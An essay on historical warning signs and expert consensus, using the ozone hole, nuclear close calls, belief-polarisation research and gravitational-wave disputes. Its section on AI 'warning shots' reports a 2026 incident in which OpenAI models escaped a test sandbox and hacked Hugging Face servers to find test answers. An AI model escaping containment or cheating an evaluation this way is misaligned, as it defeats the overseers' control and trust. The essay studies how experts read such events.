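# Historical warning signs that did or did not create consensus among rival expert camps

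## What counts as a warning sign, and three kinds of agreement about it

A warning sign is an observation, accident or near miss that some experts take as evidence of a larger danger to come. It can be a leak at a chemical plant, a cluster of unexplained illnesses, or a false alarm on a radar screen. Other experts may attribute the same event to a faulty instrument or a different cause, or take it as proof that the safeguards work. Some warning signs have ended such disputes, while others have had no effect on them or have given each side new arguments.

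The discovery of the ozone hole is the usual example of a warning that worked. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was dropping steeply every spring. Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chemists had argued since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy it. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that led to the phase-out of CFCs. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of such events from the history of technology, lists the treaty among the results of the discovery.

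Experts have cited nuclear false alarms and similar incidents as evidence both of danger and of safety. Several times since 1945, warning systems have reported an attack that was not under way, and no missiles were launched in response. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort*, which studies these and other close calls using declassified documents and interviews, concludes that the world "has, indeed, been lucky". *"On the brink"—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) examines 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concludes that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons behaved prudently and that none of the incidents came very near to war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) compiles 60 historical incidents but does not rate how close each came to war, because experts disagree about this.

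### Near misses and camps

A near miss is an event that could have led to disaster and did not. Many specialists define it more narrowly. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines it as an event with a nontrivial expectation of ending in disaster that, "by chance", does not. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes an almost complete chain of events, in which one further event would have produced the accident. These definitions are sensible for aircraft and oil rigs, where engineers can often reconstruct the chain, but they don't suit a dispute like the nuclear one. The rival camps there disagree about whether chance or good judgement prevented disaster, so accepting "by chance" as part of the definition means taking a side.

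In experiments on hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling, Tinsley and colleagues found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. This held for people with different levels of real expertise.

Definitions also affect which events are recorded. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes two aircraft that nearly collided over La Guardia Airport in New York. The air traffic controllers did not report the event because it technically did not fit the formal definition of an operational error. Elsewhere in the same system, officials filed similar events in separate databases depending on whether they held the controller or the pilot responsible, which made it harder to look for a common cause. Counts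 of near misses therefore partly reflect the habits of the people who file reports.

A camp is a group of experts who share background assumptions and a standing view of a risk, opposed by another such group. Camps can be schools within one science, or different professions, or an industry and its regulators. Four disputes show the range:

- Over the ozone hole, chemists who blamed CFCs faced meteorologists who blamed changes in the movement of air and others who blamed the solar cycle, while CFC manufacturers faced regulators.
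- Over the spread of Covid-19, infection-control specialists who thought the virus travelled mainly in large droplets and by touch faced aerosol scientists who thought people caught it by breathing shared air.
- Over gain-of-function research, which alters viruses in ways that may make them spread more easily or cause worse disease, virologists who defended the experiments faced epidemiologists and biosafety experts who feared that an escape could start a pandemic.
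- Over nuclear close calls, scholars such as Kenneth Waltz, who argued that deterrence makes the probability of war close to zero, faced scholars such as Scott Sagan, who pointed to accidents, false alarms and unintended escalation.

### Agreement on the sign, on the cause and on action

Describing these disputes accurately requires separating three kinds of consensus. Experts agree on the sign when they accept that the observation is real, on the cause when they accept one explanation of it, and on action when they accept one response to it.

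Any of the three can occur without the others. Suppose anglers report hundreds of dead fish below a paper mill. The mill's chemists and a university's biologists may both accept the count, while the chemists blame a heat wave and the biologists blame the mill's waste. In that case they agree only on the sign. Or they may agree that only the waste could kill that many fish but disagree about whether the anglers counted properly, in which case they agree on the cause but not the sign. Everyone may also support installing a cheap filter at the mill while still disagreeing about both the count and the cause.

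In a real case from aviation, analysts had a warning sign and a good explanation for it, but no action followed at first. The Aviation Safety Reporting System lets American pilots report hazards in confidence. Tamuz describes how its analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. The analysts had no opposing camp to persuade, but their data did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, and the agency took no corrective action until several accidents had happened.

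Policy can also change before the evidence supports it. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries, and national bans led to a de facto moratorium in the European Union. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep among the events that contributed to this, but rates the relevance of both as low. Mad cow disease spread because farmers fed cattle meat-and-bone meal, which had nothing to do with genetic modification. A change in the law is therefore weak evidence that experts interpreted a warning sign the same way, or that the sign was relevant to the danger.

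Agreement also does not guarantee that the shared reading is correct. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) studied how organisations learn from rare events. They treated agreeing on an interpretation and interpreting history correctly as separate needs that organisations have to balance, and warned that the methods they observed do not reliably achieve either. With so few events, a group can settle on a wrong account and find little evidence against it.

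### The likelihood ratio

Two experts who end up far apart after a warning sign may have read it differently, or they may have read it the same way from different starting points. The likelihood ratio tells these situations apart. It is the probability of the observation if the danger is real, divided by the probability of the same observation if the danger is not real. The rule for using it, a form of Bayes' theorem, is a single multiplication:

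new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In an imaginary group of 100 technologies that look alike from outside, 20 are dangerous and 80 are harmless, so the odds that any one of them is dangerous are 1 to 4. A certain kind of accident happens with 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones. That is 16 technologies in each group, so a technology that has had the accident is as likely to be dangerous as not. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4, and multiplying the original odds of 1 to 4 by 4 gives the same even odds.

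A more sceptical expert might start at odds of 1 to 99. If this expert accepts the same ratio of 4, the accident raises the odds to 4 to 99, a probability of just under 4%. The two experts are still far apart, at 50% and 4%, but they agree completely on what the accident showed. More accidents of the same kind would bring them together. After five in total, each independent of the others, the first expert would be at over 99% and the sceptic at about 91%.

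The experts may also disagree about the ratio itself. Suppose the sceptic thinks that contained incidents are typical of well-run systems, and so twice as probable if the danger is not real. The sceptic's ratio is then one half, so the sceptic's odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 198, while the worried expert's odds rise. Each new incident pushes them further apart, though neither has made an arithmetic error. The two nuclear camps are roughly in this position. If the ratio is 1, the event was equally probable either way and should not change anyone's odds.

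Few experts have such numbers in mind, and real accidents are rarely independent. The ratio is still useful because it lets us define "reading a sign alike" as assigning the observation roughly the same likelihood ratio, whatever the camps believed beforehand. We can then ask of the four disputes which features of a sign, and of the setting in which it appeared, let opposed experts agree in this way.

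### "Warning shots" in the debate over AI

Experts on artificial intelligence ask this question because they have a similar dispute. Some think AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Others consider this remote or speculative. Nobody can wait for the catastrophe to settle the dispute, so any evidence has to come from smaller events. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, considers the possibility that evidence of an acute risk might trigger a halt to AI development. Its research questions include which events would count as such evidence for different decision makers, and it calls for historical case studies of similar events and the reactions to them.

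The AI camps may need to read each other's work more than they need evidence. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of the AI experts agreed that catastrophic risks deserve serious attention, but 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Experts who knew such concepts tended to be more concerned about risk, and the paper suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the literature. The reverse would explain the correlation equally well, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

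The usual term in this debate is "warning shot", but AI Impacts notes that people use it and related terms inconsistently. It quotes a definition that requires a global catastrophe that lowers later risk by raising concern. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a warning shot is a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* extends the term to controlled scenarios that researchers would set up on purpose, which need not harm anyone. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), some security experts expected it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to force governments to act. The two nuclear comparisons also imply very different levels of harm, since AI Impacts rates the harm from Three Mile Island as too small to measure and the harm from Chernobyl as catastrophic for the surrounding area.

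The loose usage comes from confusing evidence with political shock. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post from 2026, sets out criteria for an event that would lead to effective action. For instance, the event should be visceral and sudden, and it should turn people against further AI development. People must also blame AI for it, even if AI was not responsible. These criteria may be right about politics, but an event that AI did not cause would provide almost no evidence about the danger from AI. Another criterion, that the observer did not fully expect the event, does concern evidence, because an event that a sceptic was certain to see whether or not the danger is real has a likelihood ratio of 1.

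Even a warning sign that convinced everybody might change little. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models the race to build highly capable AI as a contest in which the winner takes nearly everything. In the model, a warning shot can raise every player's estimate of the damage at stake but barely change the pressure to deploy first, so the players would keep racing even though they agreed on the sign and the danger. The exception is a warning shot severe enough to bring in new liability rules or similar measures that alter the payoffs.

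An incident in July 2026 put the term in the headlines. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with some safeguards reduced, when the models got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. The researcher Theo Bearman told Common Dreams that this was "a quintessential warning shot". Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, argued instead that self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that some experts thought the company was wrongly blaming the technology. All of them accept that the break-in happened, but they disagree about its cause and what to do about it.

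Earlier incidents drew far less notice. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists several, including a campaign in which an attacker used AI models to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. Its author suspects that the July incident got more attention partly because the AI companies themselves stressed its importance, while smaller security firms had published the details of the Mexican case. The author also concedes that the July incident differed in substance, because OpenAI's model had found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw.

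## How reasonable people can read the same sign in opposite ways

The experts who disagreed about the July break-in had much the same public reports, but they differed over other things, such as how far to trust a company's account of its own accident. A camp's auxiliary assumptions are the beliefs about instruments, sources or mechanisms that it needs to connect an observation with its view of the danger. Two camps can have all the same evidence and still assign it different likelihood ratios, because each works out the ratio from its own auxiliary assumptions.

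### No observation tests a hypothesis alone

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that to derive a prediction from a hypothesis, a physicist also has to assume that the apparatus works, that nothing else is disturbing it and that the theories used to build it are true. If the prediction fails, logic shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument from physics to all knowledge, and held that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their other beliefs.

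In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted. Astronomers kept the law and attributed the discrepancy to an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where they expected it. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, some of them proposed another unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. But Vulcan does not exist. The error was in Newton's law, and Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915. In both cases, astronomers could not have told from the orbit alone whether the law was wrong or only the auxiliary assumption that they knew of all the planets.

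### A worked example

Suppose both camps agree on how reliable an instrument's warning sign is. A working instrument gives the sign with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 4. A faulty one gives the sign half the time whether or not the danger is real, so its sign is no evidence about the danger.

Camp A initially puts the probability of the danger at 50% and is 90% sure that the instrument works. It calculates the probability of the sign as 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 if the danger is real, and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23 if it is not. Camp B does the same calculation, but initially puts the probability of the danger at 10% and is only 10% sure that the instrument works.

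| | Camp A | Camp B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sign if the danger is real | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Probability of the sign if it is not | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Belief in the danger, before and after | 50% → 77% | 10% → 11% |
| Trust in the instrument, before and after | 90% → 90% | 10% → 5.5% |

The gap between the camps grows from 40 points to 66, and neither has made a mistake. B's trust in the instrument also falls by almost half. Because B thought the danger unlikely, B gave a working instrument only a 26% chance of producing the sign, against 50% for a faulty one. The sign is therefore evidence for B that the instrument is faulty. A's trust does not change, because A thought a working instrument and a faulty one were equally likely to produce the sign.

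Whether more signs from the same instrument would help depends on what kind of fault B suspects. If a faulty instrument behaves like a tossed coin, it will rarely give ten signs in a row, so after ten B would put the probability of danger at almost 60%. If B suspects that the needle has stuck in one position, ten signs are no more surprising than one. B would then keep the probability at about 10% and lose nearly all remaining trust in the instrument. The scientists who processed satellite readings of ozone faced this kind of choice when some values came out improbably low.

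### When opposite conclusions are rational

Both camps in the example became more worried, though B only barely. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) calls this parallel updating. It reserves the word polarisation for cases in which two people with opposed views see the same data and each becomes more certain of their own view. Psychologists had often treated polarisation as simply irrational, but the paper shows that it can follow from ordinary probability theory.

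In one of their illustrations, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. They agree completely about what good chess looks like, and they agree that White is winning. But Alice believes Smith is playing White and concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob believes Smith is playing Black and concludes the opposite.

Jern and colleagues assume two people who agree on every conditional probability and differ only in their starting beliefs. If those beliefs can affect how probable the sign seems only through the danger itself, seeing the sign must move both people's estimates of the danger in the same direction. If some other factor also affects how probable the sign is, their estimates can move apart. The researchers filled in the probabilities at random, 20,000 times for each of several set-ups with such a factor. The estimates moved apart in roughly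 5% to 12% of the trials, so the result doesn't depend on a freak choice of numbers.

In a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read identical descriptions of a real breakdown that the operators had safely contained. Afterwards the supporters were more certain that nuclear power is safe, and the opponents were more certain that it is unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have thought that breakdowns were inevitable and that a safe plant was one that contained them, while the opponents may have taken any breakdown as a sign that a plant was dangerous.

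For example, suppose the opponents' theory of breakdowns gives a contained breakdown a probability of 0.8 at an unsafe plant and 0.2 at a safe one, and the supporters' theory reverses these figures. After a contained breakdown, an opponent who was 70% sure the plant was unsafe and 90% sure of the opponents' theory becomes 87% sure the plant is unsafe. A supporter who started at 30% and gave the opponents' theory only a 10% chance of being right falls to 13%.

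If a breakdown raises the opponent's estimate of the danger from 70% to 87%, a year without one has to lower it, in this case to 45%. More oddly, a quiet year would have to raise the supporter's estimate from 30% to 55%, which few supporters would accept. Someone who takes both breakdowns and quiet years as good news is no longer reasoning from evidence. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red whatever colour comes up.

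The supporter has a better defence, which is to count the breakdown as bad news and its containment as separate, good news. In the model in *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024), two people polarise only if one examines just the first part of a signal and the other examines all of it. An opponent who considers only the breakdown and a supporter who also considers the containment would meet that condition.

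In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst states the limit more generally. Under standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present opinion must equal their best estimate of their own future rational opinion, so they cannot foresee which way the evidence will push them. Yet people often do foresee this. Dorst therefore rejects the standard assumptions and defends predictable polarisation as rational, which goes well beyond what Jern and colleagues claim. The standard rule is still a useful check when judging disputes between experts. If a camp can name no outcome that would lower its confidence, it is not entitled to count the actual outcome in its favour.

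Real camps usually disagree about several connected questions at once. *Change My View?* (2026) summarises models by Freeborn in which each person holds a network of beliefs, including beliefs about which sources are reliable. They can split into factions whose members agree on many questions, even though everyone is rational and sees the same data. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) proves that public information can drive rational people into lasting disagreement on every disputed issue, but that some stronger forms of polarisation cannot occur among them.

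### What the psychology experiments found

Lord, Ross and Lepper describe the best-known experiment on the subject in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford undergraduates. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. Students saw each study's result first, then details of its method with criticisms and replies. Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study as better conducted by 3.1 points on a scale from −8 to 8, and opponents rated the other study as better conducted by 1.8 points. At the end, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, by 1.5 points on a similar scale, and opponents said they had become more hostile to it, by 1.7 points.

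When the students had seen only a study's result, both groups reported shifting their views toward it. Their views diverged after they read the methods and criticisms, which gave each group grounds for distrusting the study it disliked. Jern and colleagues show that this need not be bias. In one of their models, a person who is 80% sure that the death penalty deters, and who suspects that most researchers believe otherwise and let that belief influence their results, should become about 88% sure after reading one study on each side. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the students reasoned this way.

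It is doubtful, however, that the students' views moved as they said. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got the same pattern of self-reports. Unlike the original study, they also randomly assigned other participants to different mixtures of evidence. Comparing these groups showed that people moved towards the evidence whichever side they had started on. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after, instead of asking people how much they had changed, has found polarisation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) had found it in reported change, and Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, called genuine polarisation real but infrequent. Mixed evidence seems to make people think their views have become more extreme than they actually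 have.

Jern and colleagues ran an experiment with 417 people, using invented diseases so that nobody had a stake in the answer. Participants saw a chart of how common each disease was, judged which of two classes of disease a patient had, and then saw two test results that contradicted each other. In one condition, the chart made one of the results look like an error, so a rational person should have become more certain of their first judgement. Among participants who also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain in that condition, compared with 22% in a control condition where the results should have cancelled out. The difference was in the predicted direction, but most participants still did not become more certain.

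In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), the law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues Jenkins-Smith and Braman showed Americans the credentials of fictional scientists, along with each scientist's view on a disputed risk such as climate change. People were much readier to accept a scientist as an expert when the scientist's view suited their own cultural outlook. If everyone decides who is an expert this way, each side will sincerely believe that most experts agree with it, and announcing a scientific consensus may only harden the division.

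van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, reply that the hardening has mostly failed to appear. They told half of 6,301 Americans how widely climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Those people's estimates of the agreement rose by about 17 percentage points, against less than one point in the control group. Their own belief in human causation rose much less, by 0.27 on a seven-point scale against 0.07. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, a team that includes van der Linden, tested such messages on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The messages corrected misperceptions of the consensus, slightly increased belief in climate change and did not directly increase support for public action. They worked better on people who leaned right or had less trust in climate scientists. Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), in *Rational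 Irrationality*, used models like those of Jern and colleagues to explain why some people might react the other way. By van der Linden and colleagues' account, the backfire that Cook and Lewandowsky had found among strong believers in free markets did not recur in a larger sample.

Even where people do judge evidence by its conclusion, the cause is hard to establish. In a common type of experiment, researchers describe identical methods to everyone but vary whether the result is politically welcome. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this changes more than the reader's political motive. A result that a reader dislikes is usually also one the reader has reason to find improbable, and it is sensible to doubt the method behind an improbable result.

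The participants in all of these studies were students or members of the public who spent a short time on a question. Experts know far more and often have a career invested in the answer, so the results apply to them only roughly. On the whole, the results favour the pattern in the worked example, where people change their views in the same direction but by very different amounts. The greater threat to consensus is then that sceptics will hardly change their minds after a warning sign, rather than that they will become more sceptical.

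### The experimenters' regress

It is hard to settle a dispute about an instrument by checking it when nobody agrees what a working one would show. From the late 1960s, the American physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, faint ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory, with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built their own bars and detected nothing. Weber could answer that their detectors were no good. A good detector would pick up the waves if they were there, but the physicists disagreed about whether they were.

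The sociologist Harry Collins, who began interviewing these physicists in 1972, named this circle the experimenters' regress. Franklin (1999), a critic of the idea, defines it in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* as a circle in which the correct outcome is the one that good apparatus gives, and good apparatus is whatever gives the correct outcome. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2016) traces the argument to a 1975 paper on why replication alone could not settle the matter. Weber made full use of the freedom this left him. According to Nautilus, he pointed out that the standard formula for a detector's sensitivity rested on untested assumptions, and suggested that the bars might hold stored energy that a passing wave would release.

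Yet the physicists did reach agreement. Collins (2011) reports that by about 1975 no one except Weber believed he had seen the waves, and Weber never gave way. Critics had found errors in the analysis, including apparent coincidences between two detectors whose clocks were hours apart. They had also calibrated the detectors by feeding in electrical pulses of known energy and checking whether the pulses registered. Franklin thinks checks like these provided good reasons that broke the circle. Collins replies that the calibration could count against Weber only because Weber accepted an electrical pulse as a fair stand-in for a gravitational wave. The difference between these views matters little for understanding consensus. The check worked because Weber and his critics had both accepted the assumption it depended on.

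### How much proof to demand

Camps may also agree on every probability but disagree about whether the evidence is enough. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more proof that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of error in such a decision inductive risk.

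The standard of proof can be worked out from the costs. Responding to a danger is worthwhile when

probability of the danger × cost of missing it > probability of no danger × cost of a false alarm

If missing the danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, a probability of danger above 10% is enough to justify acting. If a false alarm would be nine times as bad as missing the danger, the probability must be above 90%. In the worked example, if camp B held the first view and camp A the second, camp B would call for precautions even though it puts the probability at only 11%, while camp A, at 77%, would wait for more research.

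The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, because they can report a probability and let others weigh the consequences of error. Heather Douglas answered in 2000 that those consequences matter much earlier in the research. One of Douglas's cases was research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examining rat liver slides had to decide whether borderline growths were tumours. Counting the doubtful ones makes false alarms more likely, and leaving them out makes missed dangers more likely, so the figures policy makers receive may already reflect a judgement about which error is worse. Hicks and Lobato report that philosophers of science now generally accept that values can play legitimate roles in science, though they still argue over whether scientists should disclose theirs. Douglas allows values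 to affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to replace evidence.

### What a shared reading requires

Camps that want to read a sign the same way can agree on the auxiliary assumptions before it appears. Suppose camps A and B test their instrument on known sources until both are sure it works. Both then assign the sign a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises A's confidence from 50% to 80% and B's from 10% to 31%. The gap between them grows from 40 to 49 points, but now that they share a ratio, further independent signs would close it. They have to test the instrument first because once the sign has appeared, each camp knows which verdict on the instrument would suit it.

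Some signs do not depend on the disputed assumption, because no likely fault could produce them. Suppose the reading is a detailed pattern that rises and falls each week with one factory's output, and a faulty instrument would show such a pattern only once in a thousand times. The other numbers in the example stay the same. Camp B still begins with 10% trust in the instrument, but now assigns the sign a ratio of 3.9, almost the same as camp A's. B's belief in the danger rises to 30%, and its trust in the instrument to 97%.

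## The ozone hole: rival explanations put to a shared test

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone. Manufacturers liked these gases because they react with almost nothing, but Molina and Rowland pointed out that this also meant nothing in the lower atmosphere would remove them. The gases would drift upwards for years until they reached the stratosphere, which lies roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up and holds most of the world's ozone. Ultraviolet light would split them there and release chlorine atoms. A single chlorine atom could destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because the reactions that destroy ozone also regenerate the chlorine.

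The manufacturers resisted, and DuPont, the largest of them, objected that nobody had measured any loss of ozone and that the prediction rested on computer models with uncertain chemistry. In 1975 newspaper advertisements, it promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone, but it did not say what evidence would be enough.

Model predictions of ozone loss kept changing as chemists remeasured the reaction rates. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued CFC emissions would eventually remove about 7% of the world's ozone. Its estimate rose to more than 16% in 1979 and fell to between 2% and 4% in 1984. Meanwhile, the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden had banned CFCs from most spray cans based on the theory alone, but other uses kept growing.

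Chemists expected the damage to appear first at a height of about 40 kilometres, where there is little ozone to lose. According to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), chemists expected total ozone overhead to fall by only about 1% per decade. Natural variation and instrument errors would hide such a small change for at least a decade, so neither camp thought measurements would settle the matter soon, and nobody expected the first clear loss to appear over Antarctica.

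### How scientists came to believe the low readings

Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units. A hundred units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick if brought down to the ground. The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley Bay station since the 1950s, when October averages were around 300 units. In the early 1980s, the October averages dropped towards 200.

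The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi had also found unusually low ozone, using balloons launched from Syowa station in 1982. Chubachi presented the results at a conference in Greece in 1984, where they attracted little notice. According to a reader's comment on *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin, 2017), an article on the climate science blog RealClimate, people at the conference advised Chubachi to check the instrument's calibration. The advice was reasonable, because one year of strange readings from one station could not show a decline, and a badly calibrated instrument was a more likely cause than an atmospheric change that no model had predicted.

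The British team had similar doubts about its own figures. On 10 October 1983 its member Jonathan Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre to report values of around 200 units. He asked whether satellites had confirmed them and whether the 1982 eruption of El Chichón might be the cause. Wallops launched balloons and rockets, but the Goddard centre ran the ozone satellite. Staff at Wallops forwarded the letter to a colleague, but Bhartia and McPeters found no record that the colleague contacted Goddard.

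Goddard could not have answered anyway, because it did not process that spring's satellite data until June 1984. A value of 200 would not have caused much alarm either, because satellites had occasionally recorded such values over Antarctica since 1970. The decline was alarming, but only a long series could show it. In a comment on Gavin's article, written from Halley, Shanklin recalls plotting the lowest spring values year by year and says that this plot convinced Joseph Farman, the head of the team.

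Instruments on the Nimbus-7 satellite measured ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere, and software converted the light into an amount of ozone by comparing it with 21 standard profiles. These profiles ran from 200 to 650 units, because no one had measured a profile below 200. When a value fell far outside that range, the software could not calculate it reliably and flagged it.

In June 1984 the Goddard team saw that many of the flags from the previous September and October lay over Antarctica. The satellite was years past its design life, so they first suspected a fault, but they soon ruled one out. They then turned to the ground station at the South Pole, which they had long trusted as a check. It had reported normal ozone, about twice the satellite's figure. The station was wrong because, Gavin explains, its operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument. This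 was a small example of the experimenters' regress, since the team was testing a good instrument against a bad reading and had no independent way to tell which was correct. The Halley Bay figures would have helped, but they were not in the international data books the team used.

New readings from the South Pole in October 1984 matched the satellite data. In December the NASA team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference in Prague the following August. Farman, Brian Gardiner and Shanklin published their findings before the conference, in the May 1985 issue of *Nature*. Their paper reported the decline and suggested that chlorine from CFCs was the cause. At Prague the NASA team showed the first satellite map of the hole, which covered the whole continent. Rowland passed a copy to the *New York Times*, which printed it that November.

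NASA's software flagged the low ozone values but kept them, and Bhartia and McPeters say that the team found the problem within hours of processing the data. Both belonged to that team and have a stake in the story, but the conference summary they submitted five months before Farman's paper came out supports their account. Many textbooks say instead that a NASA computer threw the values away as errors, and that nobody noticed until Farman's paper sent the scientists back to their tapes. Gavin had often repeated this version but gave it up after looking for a source.

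Farman was less forgiving in an oral history interview that another reader quotes under the article. He said that the software had flagged about 70% of one October's data while "no-one was looking at it". The accounts also differ on details such as the month processing began, but all describe people who held separate pieces of the evidence and did not know of each other's work.

After the Prague conference, hardly any specialist doubted that the hole was real. In *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, the Antarctic chapter of a 1988 international assessment, Hartmann, Watson and colleagues report that the satellite's October average for a band around the edge of the continent fell from 333 units in 1979 to 240 in 1984. By 1987 the loss over Antarctica had reached about 150 units, while the possible error in the satellite's calibration was only 10 to 15. Instruments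 on the ground, on balloons and in orbit all showed the same decline, and no single fault could have affected all three.

### Three explanations

Scientists agreed that the ozone hole existed but not on what caused it. The hole did not immediately prove Molina and Rowland right, because their theory in its existing form had not predicted it. Hartmann and colleagues wrote that none of the chemical models had forecast a change of this size. Based on those models, CFCs were an unlikely cause of such a large loss at such a low altitude, unless the chemistry was incomplete. Three groups of scientists offered different explanations of what everyone had overlooked.

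The first group, mostly chemists, proposed that clouds in the Antarctic stratosphere turned harmless chlorine compounds into forms that attack ozone. A second group, mostly meteorologists, thought the ozone had moved. Ozone forms mainly over the tropics, and winds carry it towards the poles and downwards. If the air over Antarctica had begun to rise in spring, ozone-poor air from below would have replaced the ozone-rich air. *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Zurer, 1987), a report for *Chemical & Engineering News*, describes their proposed mechanism. They thought warmer or cooler seas had weakened the large atmospheric waves that bring heat and ozone south, and that the stratosphere, which has little mass, had reacted strongly to a small change beneath it.

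Linwood Callis and Murali Natarajan of NASA attributed the ozone hole to the sun. Particles from the sun create nitrogen oxides at the top of the atmosphere, and these also destroy ozone. Solar activity had peaked in 1979, and nitrogen oxides from that peak could have sunk into the stratosphere over the following winters.

Each explanation had different consequences for gases other than ozone:

| | Chlorine on polar clouds | Rising air | Solar cycle |
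|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine monoxide, formed when chlorine attacks ozone | Very high | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Nitrogen oxides | Very low | No clear prediction | Very high |
| Long-lived gases from the ground, such as nitrous oxide | Steady or falling | Rising while ozone falls | No clear prediction |
| Height of the greatest loss | Lower stratosphere | Lower stratosphere | Near the top of the stratosphere |

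A measurement is discriminating when rival explanations predict clearly different results for it, as with nitrous oxide. Suppose a rise in nitrous oxide was 90% likely if the air was moving upwards and 10% likely if chlorine was destroying the ozone. Finding a rise would then multiply the odds in favour of rising air by nine, and finding none would divide them by nine. The height of the ozone loss could not separate chlorine from rising air, because both explanations put the loss in the same layer, but it could count heavily against the solar explanation.

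Much of the early argument was about evidence that could not distinguish between the rival explanations. Ka Kit Tung, one of the meteorologists, pointed out that wherever ozone had fallen, the temperature had fallen too, as one would expect if the circulation had changed. But ozone warms the air by absorbing sunlight, so a loss from any cause would cool it. Hartmann and colleagues compared several models and found that the missing ozone alone would make the air about 4 °C colder in October at the height where the cooling was greatest. The observed cooling was about the same, so the correlation, though real, had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

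NOAA's *Science Introduction*, an extract from the plan for the 1987 research flights, reports another correlation. From 1957 to 1985, October ozone at Halley Bay tended to be low when the southern seas were warm, with a coefficient of −0.74. But two quantities that each drift in one direction for decades will correlate even if they are unrelated, and the planners noted that no causal mechanism was evident.

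The meteorologists also had a serious objection to the chlorine theory. Satellite data showed ozone falling as far north as 45° south, where no polar clouds form. Mark Schoeberl of NASA asked how chemistry on those clouds could explain this loss. Rowland replied that other fine particles, present throughout the stratosphere, might allow the same reactions. Hartmann and colleagues later suggested another possibility, that air from the hole spreads north when the polar winds break down each spring. They thought ozone loss in the middle latitudes offered little insight into the cause, since either theory could explain it.

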